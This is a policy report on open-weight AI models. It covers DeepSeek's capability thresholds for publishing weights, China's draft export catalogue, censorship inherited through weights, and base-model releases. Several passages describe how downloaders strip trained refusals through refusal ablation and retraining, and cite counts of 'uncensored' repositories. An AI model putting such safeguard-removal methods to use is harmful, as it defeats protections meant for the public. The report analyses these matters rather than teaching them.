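The last dispute is about substitutes for ordinary fine-tuning, and the two pessimistic arguments lead to different predictions about them. High costs would make rented training more valuable, whereas a halt to new releases would mean that open recipes and steering could be applied only to ageing models. Tiered release might also create a substitute, if sandboxes allowed training. The society could then adapt a stronger model than any it could download, but the operator could object to the society's doctrine or end its access.

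## Whether developers will keep publishing weights above capability thresholds

In an account of how it trains its models, DeepSeek said it released all their weights under the MIT License, which lets people do almost anything with them. On 3 December 2026, it posted on its website a summary of a policy that sets conditions its strongest models must meet before it will publish their weights. DeepSeek hasn't withheld any particular model's weights, and it says it is still committed to open weights, but it no longer promises to publish everything.

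### How DeepSeek decides

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes the four areas of risk the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer a model, modify it or shut it down.

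In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier models that other companies offer only through services they control, and uses the result to place the model in one of three levels. The table is based on *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) and a shorter account on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
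|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service filters and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

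A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the margin is the gap between that level and the risk that remains after safeguards. There is no formula for either. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing.

DeepSeek compares models separately in each risk area, so a model's overall ranking doesn't determine its level. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding, which is mostly building web pages. A DeepSeek model wouldn't reach L3 just by doing the same, because web design isn't one of the four risks. But a model that was mediocre overall could reach L3 if it were very good at finding flaws in other people's software.

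In each area, the evaluation tests what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Testing for tendencies makes sense for a chatbot on DeepSeek's own servers, because a model that could deceive people but doesn't tend to is safer than one that does it readily. A good result on that test is less reassuring when the weights are public, because retraining changes a model's tendencies. The Catholic society would rely on this to give a model a new moral outlook, and somebody with worse aims could rely on it too.

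DeepSeek partly accounts for this. Its online service filters inputs and outputs, but the downloadable weights don't include those filters. 刘 reports that every model intended for download must therefore be tested in all four areas with the filters off. But these tests leave in place any refusals DeepSeek has trained into the model, which people who download the weights can also remove.

In its 2025 test of gpt-oss, OpenAI went further and retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained copy was slightly better at biology than the open models then available, but it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for both risks. A test like this comes closer to measuring what an outsider could do with the weights, but the result depends on how much effort the developer puts into the retraining.

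### Two channels

DeepSeek assesses online access to a model separately from the publication of its weights. According to Exame, permission to offer a model through the website or the API (the connection that lets other companies' programs use it) doesn't cover publishing its weights. DeepSeek could therefore sell everyone access to a model without letting them download it.

The society could still prompt a model like that, but it couldn't retrain or steer it unless DeepSeek offered those as services.

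Releasing a model in stages would be less of a loss than never publishing its weights. If DeepSeek sold access to a model for three months before publishing the weights, a society that was already five months behind the frontier would be eight months behind, but it would still get the model.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, substitute a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the abilities would be best for society, and Alibaba and Tencent have already tried this with hacking skills.

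Manipulation is harder to remove, because a model that can explain a doctrine well enough to move a doubter uses much the same skills as one that talks people into false beliefs. A developer might leave virology out of the training text, but it probably couldn't take out persuasion without making the model a worse teacher and writer. If an otherwise harmless model reached L3 for manipulation alone, DeepSeek might not realistically be able to remove the ability, and would then have to justify the release or withhold the weights.

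The licence may also matter. 程 reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms for open releases will cover harms in all four areas, whereas the MIT License doesn't restrict what people use a model for. A ban on harmful manipulation presumably wouldn't stop a catechism class from using a model, but it might stop a political party from using one to tailor its message to each voter.

### Why the kind of threshold matters

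Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on a test of dangerous biological skill in January 2027, and the top score rises by 2 points a month. The best open model is five months behind, so it scores 90. One government bans publishing the weights of any model that matches or beats the best closed model. Another bans publishing the weights of any model that scores 110 or more.

The first government's limit is relative to the frontier and rises with it, so it never blocks a release as long as open models are behind. In December 2029, 35 months later, the best closed model scores 170 and the best open one scores 160, and the lag is still five months.

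The second government sets an absolute limit of 110, which has no effect until open models reach that score in November 2027. From then on, the best models developers can publish score just below 110. Closed models passed 110 in June 2027, so by December 2029 the lag is 30 months. More generally, once a fixed limit of A has taken effect, open models are t − (A − F)/g months behind, where F is the closed score at the start, g is the number of points it rises each month, and t is the number of months since the start.

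The first rule would hardly affect the society. Under the second, its models in 2029 would be no better than those of 2027, at least in abilities that improve along with the dangerous one. If developers learned to separate the dangerous ability from the others, the society could have a model that was up to date in everything except biology.

An absolute limit is easier to justify on safety grounds, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous when a closed model can do it better. A relative limit would allow the release of such a model as soon as closed models surpassed it. The best argument for a relative limit is that it gives defenders some months to use the stronger closed models first, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers can look for them with an open one. That may be enough time to patch a web browser, but if Amodei is right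 about biology, it isn't enough to prepare for an engineered virus.

A developer that withholds a model for exceeding a fixed limit on risk could later publish it without changing the limit, because the risk from a given capability falls as defences improve. If the limit were on capability instead, the model would stay withheld until someone raised the limit. DeepSeek's red lines are limits on risk, so a model it withholds in 2027 might fall within them by 2029, though probably not if DeepSeek withheld it because of biological risks.

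### When a moving limit stops moving

DeepSeek's three levels are relative to published models, but its red lines could be fixed. Suppose the best published model scores 90 and DeepSeek has a new one that scores 92. The new model is L2, so it needs a red-line analysis even though it is well behind the frontier. If DeepSeek's experts set the red line at the level of risk that corresponds to a score of 110, and every other developer does the same, open models will stop at 110, as they would under the second government's rule. Open models will stay a constant distance behind the frontier only if the red lines move too or some developer ignores them.

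If even one rival published a model that scored 115, any DeepSeek model below 115 would become L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after the ordinary evaluation. DeepSeek seems to have considered this, because 程 says its risk estimates must record both "marginal contribution" and "cumulative contribution". The marginal contribution is presumably the danger that a release adds to what is already public, and the cumulative contribution is the total of many such additions. The weight the committee gives to each will matter a good deal, because every release in a long series can look harmless by itself.

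The limit could also take effect because the frontier slowed down. 刘 reports that OpenAI has paused some internal training for safety reasons, and that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In the example, if closed models stopped at 110 in June 2027 while open ones kept improving, the open models would catch up in November and enter L3, so a pause as long as the lag would be enough. Closed developers that slow down for safety could therefore cause DeepSeek to withhold weights it would otherwise have published.

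The lag may be short enough for this to happen. In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated it at about three months on average, while the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight. Estimates from Mozilla and Hugging Face in 2026 fall between two and five months. These estimates all measure general ability, but DeepSeek's levels depend on ability in each risk area, where the lag could be longer or already zero.

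DeepSeek can test its own models with the filters off, but it can usually test its rivals' closed models only with the filters on. It may therefore underestimate what the rivals' models can do and put its own model in L3 too early.

### Who checks

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but the people who approve a release work for the company that gains or loses by it. 刘 reasonably doubts that a company will follow its own rules when they conflict with its commercial interests.

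Outsiders will have some evidence about DeepSeek's decisions. DeepSeek says that the model card accompanying each release will confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results and give the reasons for the decision. It also commissioned Concordia AI (安远AI), a safety organisation, to assess one of its V4 models independently, and Concordia published the assessment on 25 November. But model cards cover only the models that DeepSeek releases. Decisions to withhold a model matter most to the society, and DeepSeek could make them without publishing much about why.

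### What governments can do about published weights

Laws tend to use fixed thresholds because they are easier to write and enforce. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties even if they publish the weights, but the Act doesn't forbid publication. The threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training rather than on what the model can do, so as training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold can match older ones above it.

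The United States has approached the issue through export controls, which are poorly suited to published weights. Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending a product to certain countries or buyers, but when a file is on a public website, there is no particular buyer to refuse. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

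To keep weights from spreading, the American government would have to stop the first publication. Such a restriction on publishing would probably end up in court. In disputes over encryption software around 2000, American appeals courts treated source code as a form of speech. It is an open question whether a file of several trillion numbers that no person can read deserves the same protection.

Such a rule would also apply only to developers under the government's jurisdiction. The US government could make American companies test their models before release, as Amodei wants, or stop American businesses from using Chinese weights, but it couldn't stop DeepSeek from publishing them. The Chinese government could, so its decisions matter more to the supply of open weights than anything Congress does, at least while the strongest open models are Chinese.

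American law could still affect how many American models the society has to choose from. A developer that might be liable for what others do with its weights has a good reason not to publish them. A safe harbour, a legal promise that a developer who passes set tests won't be liable for later misuse, would remove much of that reason. But the tests would then become a threshold, and whether developers kept publishing would again depend on whether the pass mark was fixed or moved as frontier models improved.

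### Whether commerce will close the weights first

Many people who follow the industry suspect that companies close models mainly to make money and cite safety because it sounds better. The record of the American companies partly supports this. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its main product. OpenAI published gpt-oss but not the models behind ChatGPT. Meta, which did more than any other company to start community fine-tuning, now keeps its main Muse models closed, though it has published Muse Glimmer. In France, Mistral has published some models and kept others for paying customers. These companies give away some models and sell the ones they expect to earn most from, which they would have reason to do even without safety thresholds.

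Companies can also have both motives at once. In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4.

The Chinese developers have gone further in publishing their best work, but the evidence on whether they will continue is mixed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that companies were trying various ways to make money from the popularity of open models, that it was uncertain whether these would last, and that there was no guarantee the Chinese government would keep up its support. On the other hand, DeepSeek now has a written safety rule for withholding weights, and it hasn't withheld any for money. If it meant to close its models for profit, it could have done so without a safety rule. A cynic would answer that the rule gives it a respectable way to do so later, since customers who can't download a model have to buy access from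 DeepSeek instead of a cheaper host.

Safety and commercial motives for withholding weights are hard to tell apart at the frontier, because a model that matches the best closed ones is both the most likely to be dangerous and the one customers will pay most to use. If DeepSeek withholds its first L3 model, the decision alone will be very weak evidence of its motive.

Its treatment of weaker models will be more informative. A company worried only about safety would keep publishing its L1 models promptly, say which risk area had held a stronger model back, and publish a version without the dangerous skill if it could make one. A company worried about income would be tempted to delay L1 models too, publish only small ones, or attach a licence that stopped other companies from selling access.

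Commercial pressure can also encourage developers to publish. A developer that is losing customers may persuade itself that a risky model has an adequate margin of safety, and publish the weights to win those customers back. Releasing the weights would give the society access to them but expose everyone to the risk.

Commercial pressure is probably a greater threat to the society than safety rules are. DeepSeek's rule, if applied as written, would mostly restrict models that lead the open field or match the frontier, and the society can manage with a model that is some months old. But a developer that runs out of money, or decides that free weights are losing it sales, can stop publishing models at every level of capability, and passing safety tests would not reverse that decision. Nvidia is a partial exception because it has chips to sell, but the supply of models would be limited if it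 depended on Nvidia alone.

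## How far customization depends on Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the site's spring 2026 report, a larger share than American models, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Stan (2026) gives the same figure in *Hugging Face CEO*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, complained in August that American laboratories were building in silos.

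Much of that share belongs to Alibaba's Qwen. By mid-August, Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads that year (iXBT, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, 2026). Google's open models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million (Business Standard, *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*, 2026), while OpenAI's had 329 million (Adevărul, *China câștigă teren în cursa AI*, 2026). Qwen had about twice as many downloads as the three American companies combined.

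Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives, whereas Hugging Face found 151,448 derivatives in August. Both counts could be right, because Hugging Face can't see what people download elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's own site, ModelScope. Neither count is strong evidence that people are changing the models' values. A server that fetches a small Qwen model every time it restarts can add to the download total without anyone having changed the model.

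*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the security company 10a Labs, comes closer, because it covers only models that people have altered. The company searched Hugging Face by keyword, used GPT-5 to sort the results, and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing refusals, dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since moved between 43 and 51 per cent. Over the whole period, Chinese models accounted for 38 per cent of the repositories and Western models for 57 per cent. Qwen made up four-fifths of the Chinese share, and Meta's Llama about half of the Western one.

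These figures include compressed copies, so a model that many people repackage counts many times. They also concern refusals, and a group that wants to teach a model its own doctrine might choose different models. One prolific modifier, huihui-ai, took 61 per cent of its source models from Chinese families, while another, MuXodious, took 83 per cent from Western ones. 10a Labs concludes that people work on Qwen because it is widely used, rather than because it is Chinese. If so, most of them would switch to another good family if Qwen disappeared and one was available.

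### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The commerce ministry has been adding to this catalogue since 2001. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that recent additions have mostly been methods for processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where the rest of the world depends on China. The new draft covers the weights of strong AI models, so posting them on a public website would count as exporting technology.

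National Law Review (2026) describes the proposed treatment in detail, as does Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in his newsletter AI Under Heaven. A Chinese developer that wanted to publish a new model would have to settle four things.

1. What went into the training. If the developer used "core data", whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or social order, and offers the model as a service, it may not export the model at all. A less sensitive category, "important data", makes a licence necessary, with exceptions that include some models for which such data is no more than 0.1 per cent of the total.
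2. How strong the model is. The developer needs a licence if training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten. Meeting any one of these tests is enough.
3. Whether the technology is already public. Weights that people can already download are exempt. A first release doesn't qualify, so the exemption protects the models of 2026 and does nothing for those of 2028.
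4. How the model will leave China. For an open release, the ministry proposes an "automatic" licence, which it says a company would get more or less as soon as it reported the export. A company that only sells access through an app or an API would need no licence.

No Chinese model is known to meet the first of the three strength tests. ChinaTalk, using estimates from Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, and they often build large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each word, which reduces the number of operations.

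That design makes the parameter test more important. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, have all built models with around a trillion parameters or more, and their next ones could well exceed 2 trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could deliberately stay just under the limit, but the ranking test might still apply to its model.

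The ranking test could apply to almost any successful model. The draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts, and a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of calls it receives worldwide. A cheap model can therefore qualify by being popular. Colville notes that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in October, although stronger models were available. Even a model small enough for the Catholic society to retrain might need a licence if it ranked near the top on one of these measures.

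The 2-trillion and 10²⁶ limits are fixed, so they will cover more Chinese models each year unless the ministries raise them. The top-ten test adjusts as other models improve, but it doesn't exempt a developer who meets either fixed limit, because meeting any one of these tests is enough to require a licence.

### Registration, and what has happened since

The catalogue is still a draft, but one duty took effect on the day the ministries announced it. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and must also register those already under way. A company has to register if it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or passes control of it to a foreigner, and the ministry can add other cases. Publishing weights under a licence that lets foreigners use them would seem to count as licensing for use abroad. ChinaTalk also points to a question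 on the registration form about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

On 22 October, Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, tried to calm people down. Its post, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), said that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had registered without trouble and had completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. Bloomberg's English account, carried by The Business Times as *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), makes this sound like permission, but according to National Law Review, registration is a filing and does not grant approval. DeepSeek's release may not have been a model, since two days before the post the company had released DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster.

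Two large companies got through the paperwork within a week. Their experience isn't evidence of how the automatic licence will work, because the ministry hasn't started issuing any.

The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft. Five days later, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that both the list of technologies and the list of activities companies must register were still unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the catalogue as a proposal, so the final version had apparently not appeared by then.

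### Paperwork or a means of closure

玉渊谭天, an account tied to state television, presents the catalogue as a way of drawing boundaries. According to its post, officials began work on the catalogue in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, and two lawyers who took part said the draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. Most AI technology would remain free to leave the country. The account can be expected to give the government's preferred reading, but that reading has support elsewhere. Colville thinks the government's priority is to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, since publishing models is a key part of the leadership's AI strategy.

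He also explains how the same rules could be used to keep model weights closed. China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, usually with a wait of ten working days, but it has no established procedure for issuing them for technology. The ministry would have to create one, and could make it as quick or slow as it liked. In April 2025, China put controls on rare earths without banning their export, and supply collapsed because the ministry was slow to issue licences. Colville concludes that the ministries now have leverage to "delay, block, or channel" releases of the best open models. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance". Neither claims that the government has decided to use the rules this way.

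The disagreement looks smaller in light of Webster's argument from August that the Chinese government could already stop any company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so its tolerance of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 was a choice. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because the authorities watch the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware, but he thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. On this view, the catalogue adds little to the government's power to order a complete ban. It does make it easier to block particular releases, because an official could hold one up for six weeks without announcing a change of policy.

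The draft may also lead undecided companies to sell access to a restricted model and keep its weights private, since they would need a licence only to publish the weights. DeepSeek's own policy encourages the same choice.

In November, Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is the most worrying evidence so far for anyone who relies on Chinese models, since Qwen has more derivatives than any other model family. Ding and Anderson describe the decision as part of efforts by Chinese developers to make their models less useful to hackers. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the region, told them that the Chinese government increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

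Commercial motives may explain Alibaba's decision just as well. iXBT reports that the company had already said it intended to charge the heaviest users of its open models. The timing also fits a commercial motive better than fear of the new licence. ChinaTalk observed that companies have an incentive to release large models before the catalogue becomes final, because models already public by then are exempt. If Alibaba had mainly worried about the licence, it would have done better to publish in November, when it only had to register. It may still publish smaller versions, which would probably matter more to the society than the flagship.

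The evidence so far suggests that the catalogue will add paperwork rather than stop developers from publishing their models. That assessment would change if the final text set no deadline for issuing automatic licences, or if a large model stayed unpublished for months after its developer applied for a licence.

### Values that come with the weights

Chinese rules require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A company can meet part of this requirement with filters on its own servers, but Webster notes that developers also build "some degree of political discipline" into the weights, so people who download the model get that too.

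Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. The US government wants the world to use American AI, so independent results like Pan and Xu's are useful support for CAISI's findings.

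How much a model censors can depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A group that mostly uses a model in English might therefore not notice the censorship for a long time, even though members who ask questions in Chinese get different answers.

These tests are mostly about China, so they don't show whether a Chinese model is worse than an American one on euthanasia or private property. Gloo's Christian benchmark, in which a Qwen model came first, suggests that it needn't be. But questions about a group's values sometimes involve China. Members of a Catholic society may well ask about the agreement between the Vatican and the Chinese government on appointing bishops, or about priests who refuse to register with the state. A libertarian institute might have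 the same problem with questions about Hong Kong, and a political party with questions about Taiwan.

Whether such traits survive in a derivative depends on what the modifier did. Refusal ablation can stop a model from declining a question about Tiananmen Square, but if the model learned an official account of the event, it will presumably now give that account. Supervised fine-tuning on moral theology is also unlikely to change the model's answers about Chinese history. To change them, the modifier would have to include examples on the sensitive topics.

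In 2025, Can Rager and colleagues devised a method that searches for topics a model avoids, and applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. They found patterns consistent with censorship, including reasoning that the model cut short before giving an approved reply. Llama is American, so these traits must have come from the training that DeepSeek added. They also found that Perplexity's R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer freely, resisted censorship at full precision but again gave some refusals aligned with the Chinese Communist Party once it was quantized.

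The result for the compressed copy should worry small groups most, because they usually run quantized copies. The result covers one family of models, and nobody seems to have measured how often inherited censorship survives across the thousands of Qwen derivatives. For now, the society's engineer would have to test the exact file that members will use, in each of their languages, with questions that the training examples didn't cover.

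A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to where its values came from. The DeepSeek derivative of Llama had Western original weights but had taken on Chinese censorship. A group that retrains a Qwen model on answers from an American assistant can likewise pass on that assistant's values.

### What could replace Chinese models

Someone who wanted to avoid both the supply risk and the inherited censorship could start from a model made outside China. The table lists one substantial release from each of the main alternative developers. Some of them have since published newer models, including Meta and Nvidia in summer 2026, as Business Standard reports.

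| Developer | Model | Released | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion | Nvidia's own; allows modification and commercial use |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | Meta's own; more restrictive |
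| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Allen Institute (Ai2) | OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 |

Licences are the smallest obstacle to customization. Apache 2.0 lets people modify a model, sell the result and keep their changes private. Llama 4's licence is more restrictive, because Meta withholds the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. A Catholic society in Poland, for example, couldn't lawfully retrain the Llama 4 model Maverick.

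The Chinese lead is clearest in model size. Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026) compares the largest open model released by Chinese and American laboratories in each of seven months of 2026. The largest Chinese model ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and the comparison favors China, but it took the figures from Hugging Face. Mistral Large 3, a French model, is nearly as big as the smallest of the Chinese models in the comparison, which makes France a plausible source of very large open models even though most of the American ones listed are much smaller.

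Most people who modify models don't work at that scale. In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, because models of that size run on a laptop or a single graphics card. Google, Mistral, Ai2 and the Swiss group all publish models of about that size. Modifiers have also used somewhat larger Western models commercially. Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, commissioned Eric Hartford's Dolphin project to build one from Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small model.

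The society would probably choose a model with 20 to 70 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, Gemma 4 31B takes up 15.5 gigabytes and Apertus 70B takes up 35, so the frozen weights of either would fit on one 80-gigabyte processor with room left for LoRA training. The main drawback would be using an older model. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, four months after Gemma 4 and almost a year after Apertus. It collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise Hugging Face had recorded, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Likes measure enthusiasm rather than capability. Still, a year is a long time in this field, and Apertus was already well behind the best open models when it came out.

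In return, the society would know more about its starting model, because Ai2 and the Swiss group document their training text in enough detail for outsiders to inspect it. An engineer could look up what OLMo's training text said about the Second Vatican Council, or check whether it included church documents. Qwen's developers publish no such record. An older model with known training text might be the better choice for a group that cares more about fidelity than about programming ability.

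How much people depend on Chinese models therefore varies with what they are trying to do. A hobbyist who retrains small models would hardly notice if Chinese releases stopped. The Catholic society would lose some months of progress. A well-funded organisation that wants to retrain something close to the best closed models has few alternatives besides Mistral and perhaps Nvidia. The lag of two to five months in Hugging Face's autumn report is for the leading open models, most of which are Chinese. Without them the lag would be longer, but the published estimates don't include a figure for how much.

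The supply of Western open models might also change if Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs. Nvidia has said it wants to compete with China in open models, iXBT reports. Without Chinese competition, a Western developer could win many users by publishing a strong model, but it would no longer be under pressure from free Chinese models to publish one.

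## Whether base models are released or only finished assistants

A developer can publish the weights of the base model, the finished assistant or both. The Catholic society could give a base model the character it wants from the start, but in a finished assistant it would have to overwrite the manner, moral vocabulary and refusal habits that the developer trained in.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well different kinds of training overwrite a model's existing outlook. They collected American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They used SFT to make eleven copies of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with answers ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each copy again on new mixtures of the two parties' answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture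 made every copy neutral, even the most partisan. DPO left the most partisan copies close to their starting positions unless the new answers came mostly from the other party.

Values that replaced earlier ones can also be easier to undo. In the longest training sequences, copies that had started Republican and ended Democratic switched back on 83 per cent of questions after fine-tuning towards Republican answers, compared with 28 per cent for copies that had been Democratic throughout. In shorter sequences the gap was much smaller, at 37 per cent compared with 26. Prompts that told the reversed copies to change sides had little effect, so later retraining would be a bigger risk to a society than users who argue with the model.

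Liu and colleagues installed the original preferences themselves, using a narrow set of survey questions. A developer's post-training is longer and covers far more subjects, so it may be harder to overwrite than these results suggest.

### Which developers publish base models

The table covers one or two releases from each of the main open families.

| Release | Date | Largest model (total parameters) | Base published at that size? |
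|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | 27 billion | Yes |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 235 billion | No; smaller bases only |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 355 billion | Yes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | No base at any size |
| Apertus (Swiss universities) | September 2025 | 70 billion | Yes |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | 32 billion | Yes |
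| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 billion | Apparently not; smaller bases only |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | March 2026 | 120 billion | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Apparently not |

DeepSeek offers base versions of both V4 models, Pro and the smaller Flash. Alibaba tends to release base versions of its small and medium models but not its largest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* compares K2 with the older Qwen2.5-72B because Alibaba had not released the base version of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Moonshot may now be withholding a base model too, since its *Kimi K3* describes a finished agentic model.

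Developers say more about why they publish base models than about why they don't. Qwen recommends its 35-billion-parameter base model for fine-tuning and research, and advises against talking to it directly. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) presents the base model and its training text as the project's main contributions. Its developers also released two assistants, mainly to show what others could make from the base model. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained why it didn't release a base model for gpt-oss.

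Developers might withhold a base model because it gives competitors a good starting point for their own assistants. It also lacks trained refusals, so a release policy that considers safeguards, like DeepSeek's, might block the base model but allow the finished assistant. Few people want a base model, either. In a listing of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection, the base had 4,700 downloads, compared with 96,300 for the first assistant and 220,000 for the later reasoning model. If release conditions tighten, developers may drop the base checkpoint first, because few users would complain.

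The society would still have several base models to choose from, because the Gemma, OLMo, Apertus and Qwen families each include one with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. An organisation working near the frontier has far fewer choices. DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model takes up about 1.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte processors before any training starts.

### Why "base" has become a less exact word

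Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as training on a mix of general text and more specialised material, often including code, mathematics and examples written as instructions. Developers usually count the result as a base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, treats midtraining as the second of three stages of base model training.

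*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next used hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic, long-context data in midtraining. Qwen also trains its 35-billion-parameter base model on the markers that separate turns in a chat, so that people can fine-tune it with less compute.

Outsiders often can't tell what a base model was trained on. On Qwen's page for its 9-billion-parameter base, a developer asked whether the training data included any chat, instruction or reasoning examples. The description called the model "pre-trained only" in one place but listed its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" in another. Assistant text can also enter the training data by accident, because the web now contains so much of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule this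 out for recent Llama and Mistral bases.

Training a model on another assistant's text may pass on that assistant's values, even when the text contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues gave teacher models with known political, religious or educational leanings 5,000 questions from a standard test, such as a set of school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' leanings in every combination tested. Midtraining uses far more text, which could strengthen the effect, but the text often comes from several sources, whose leanings could average out.

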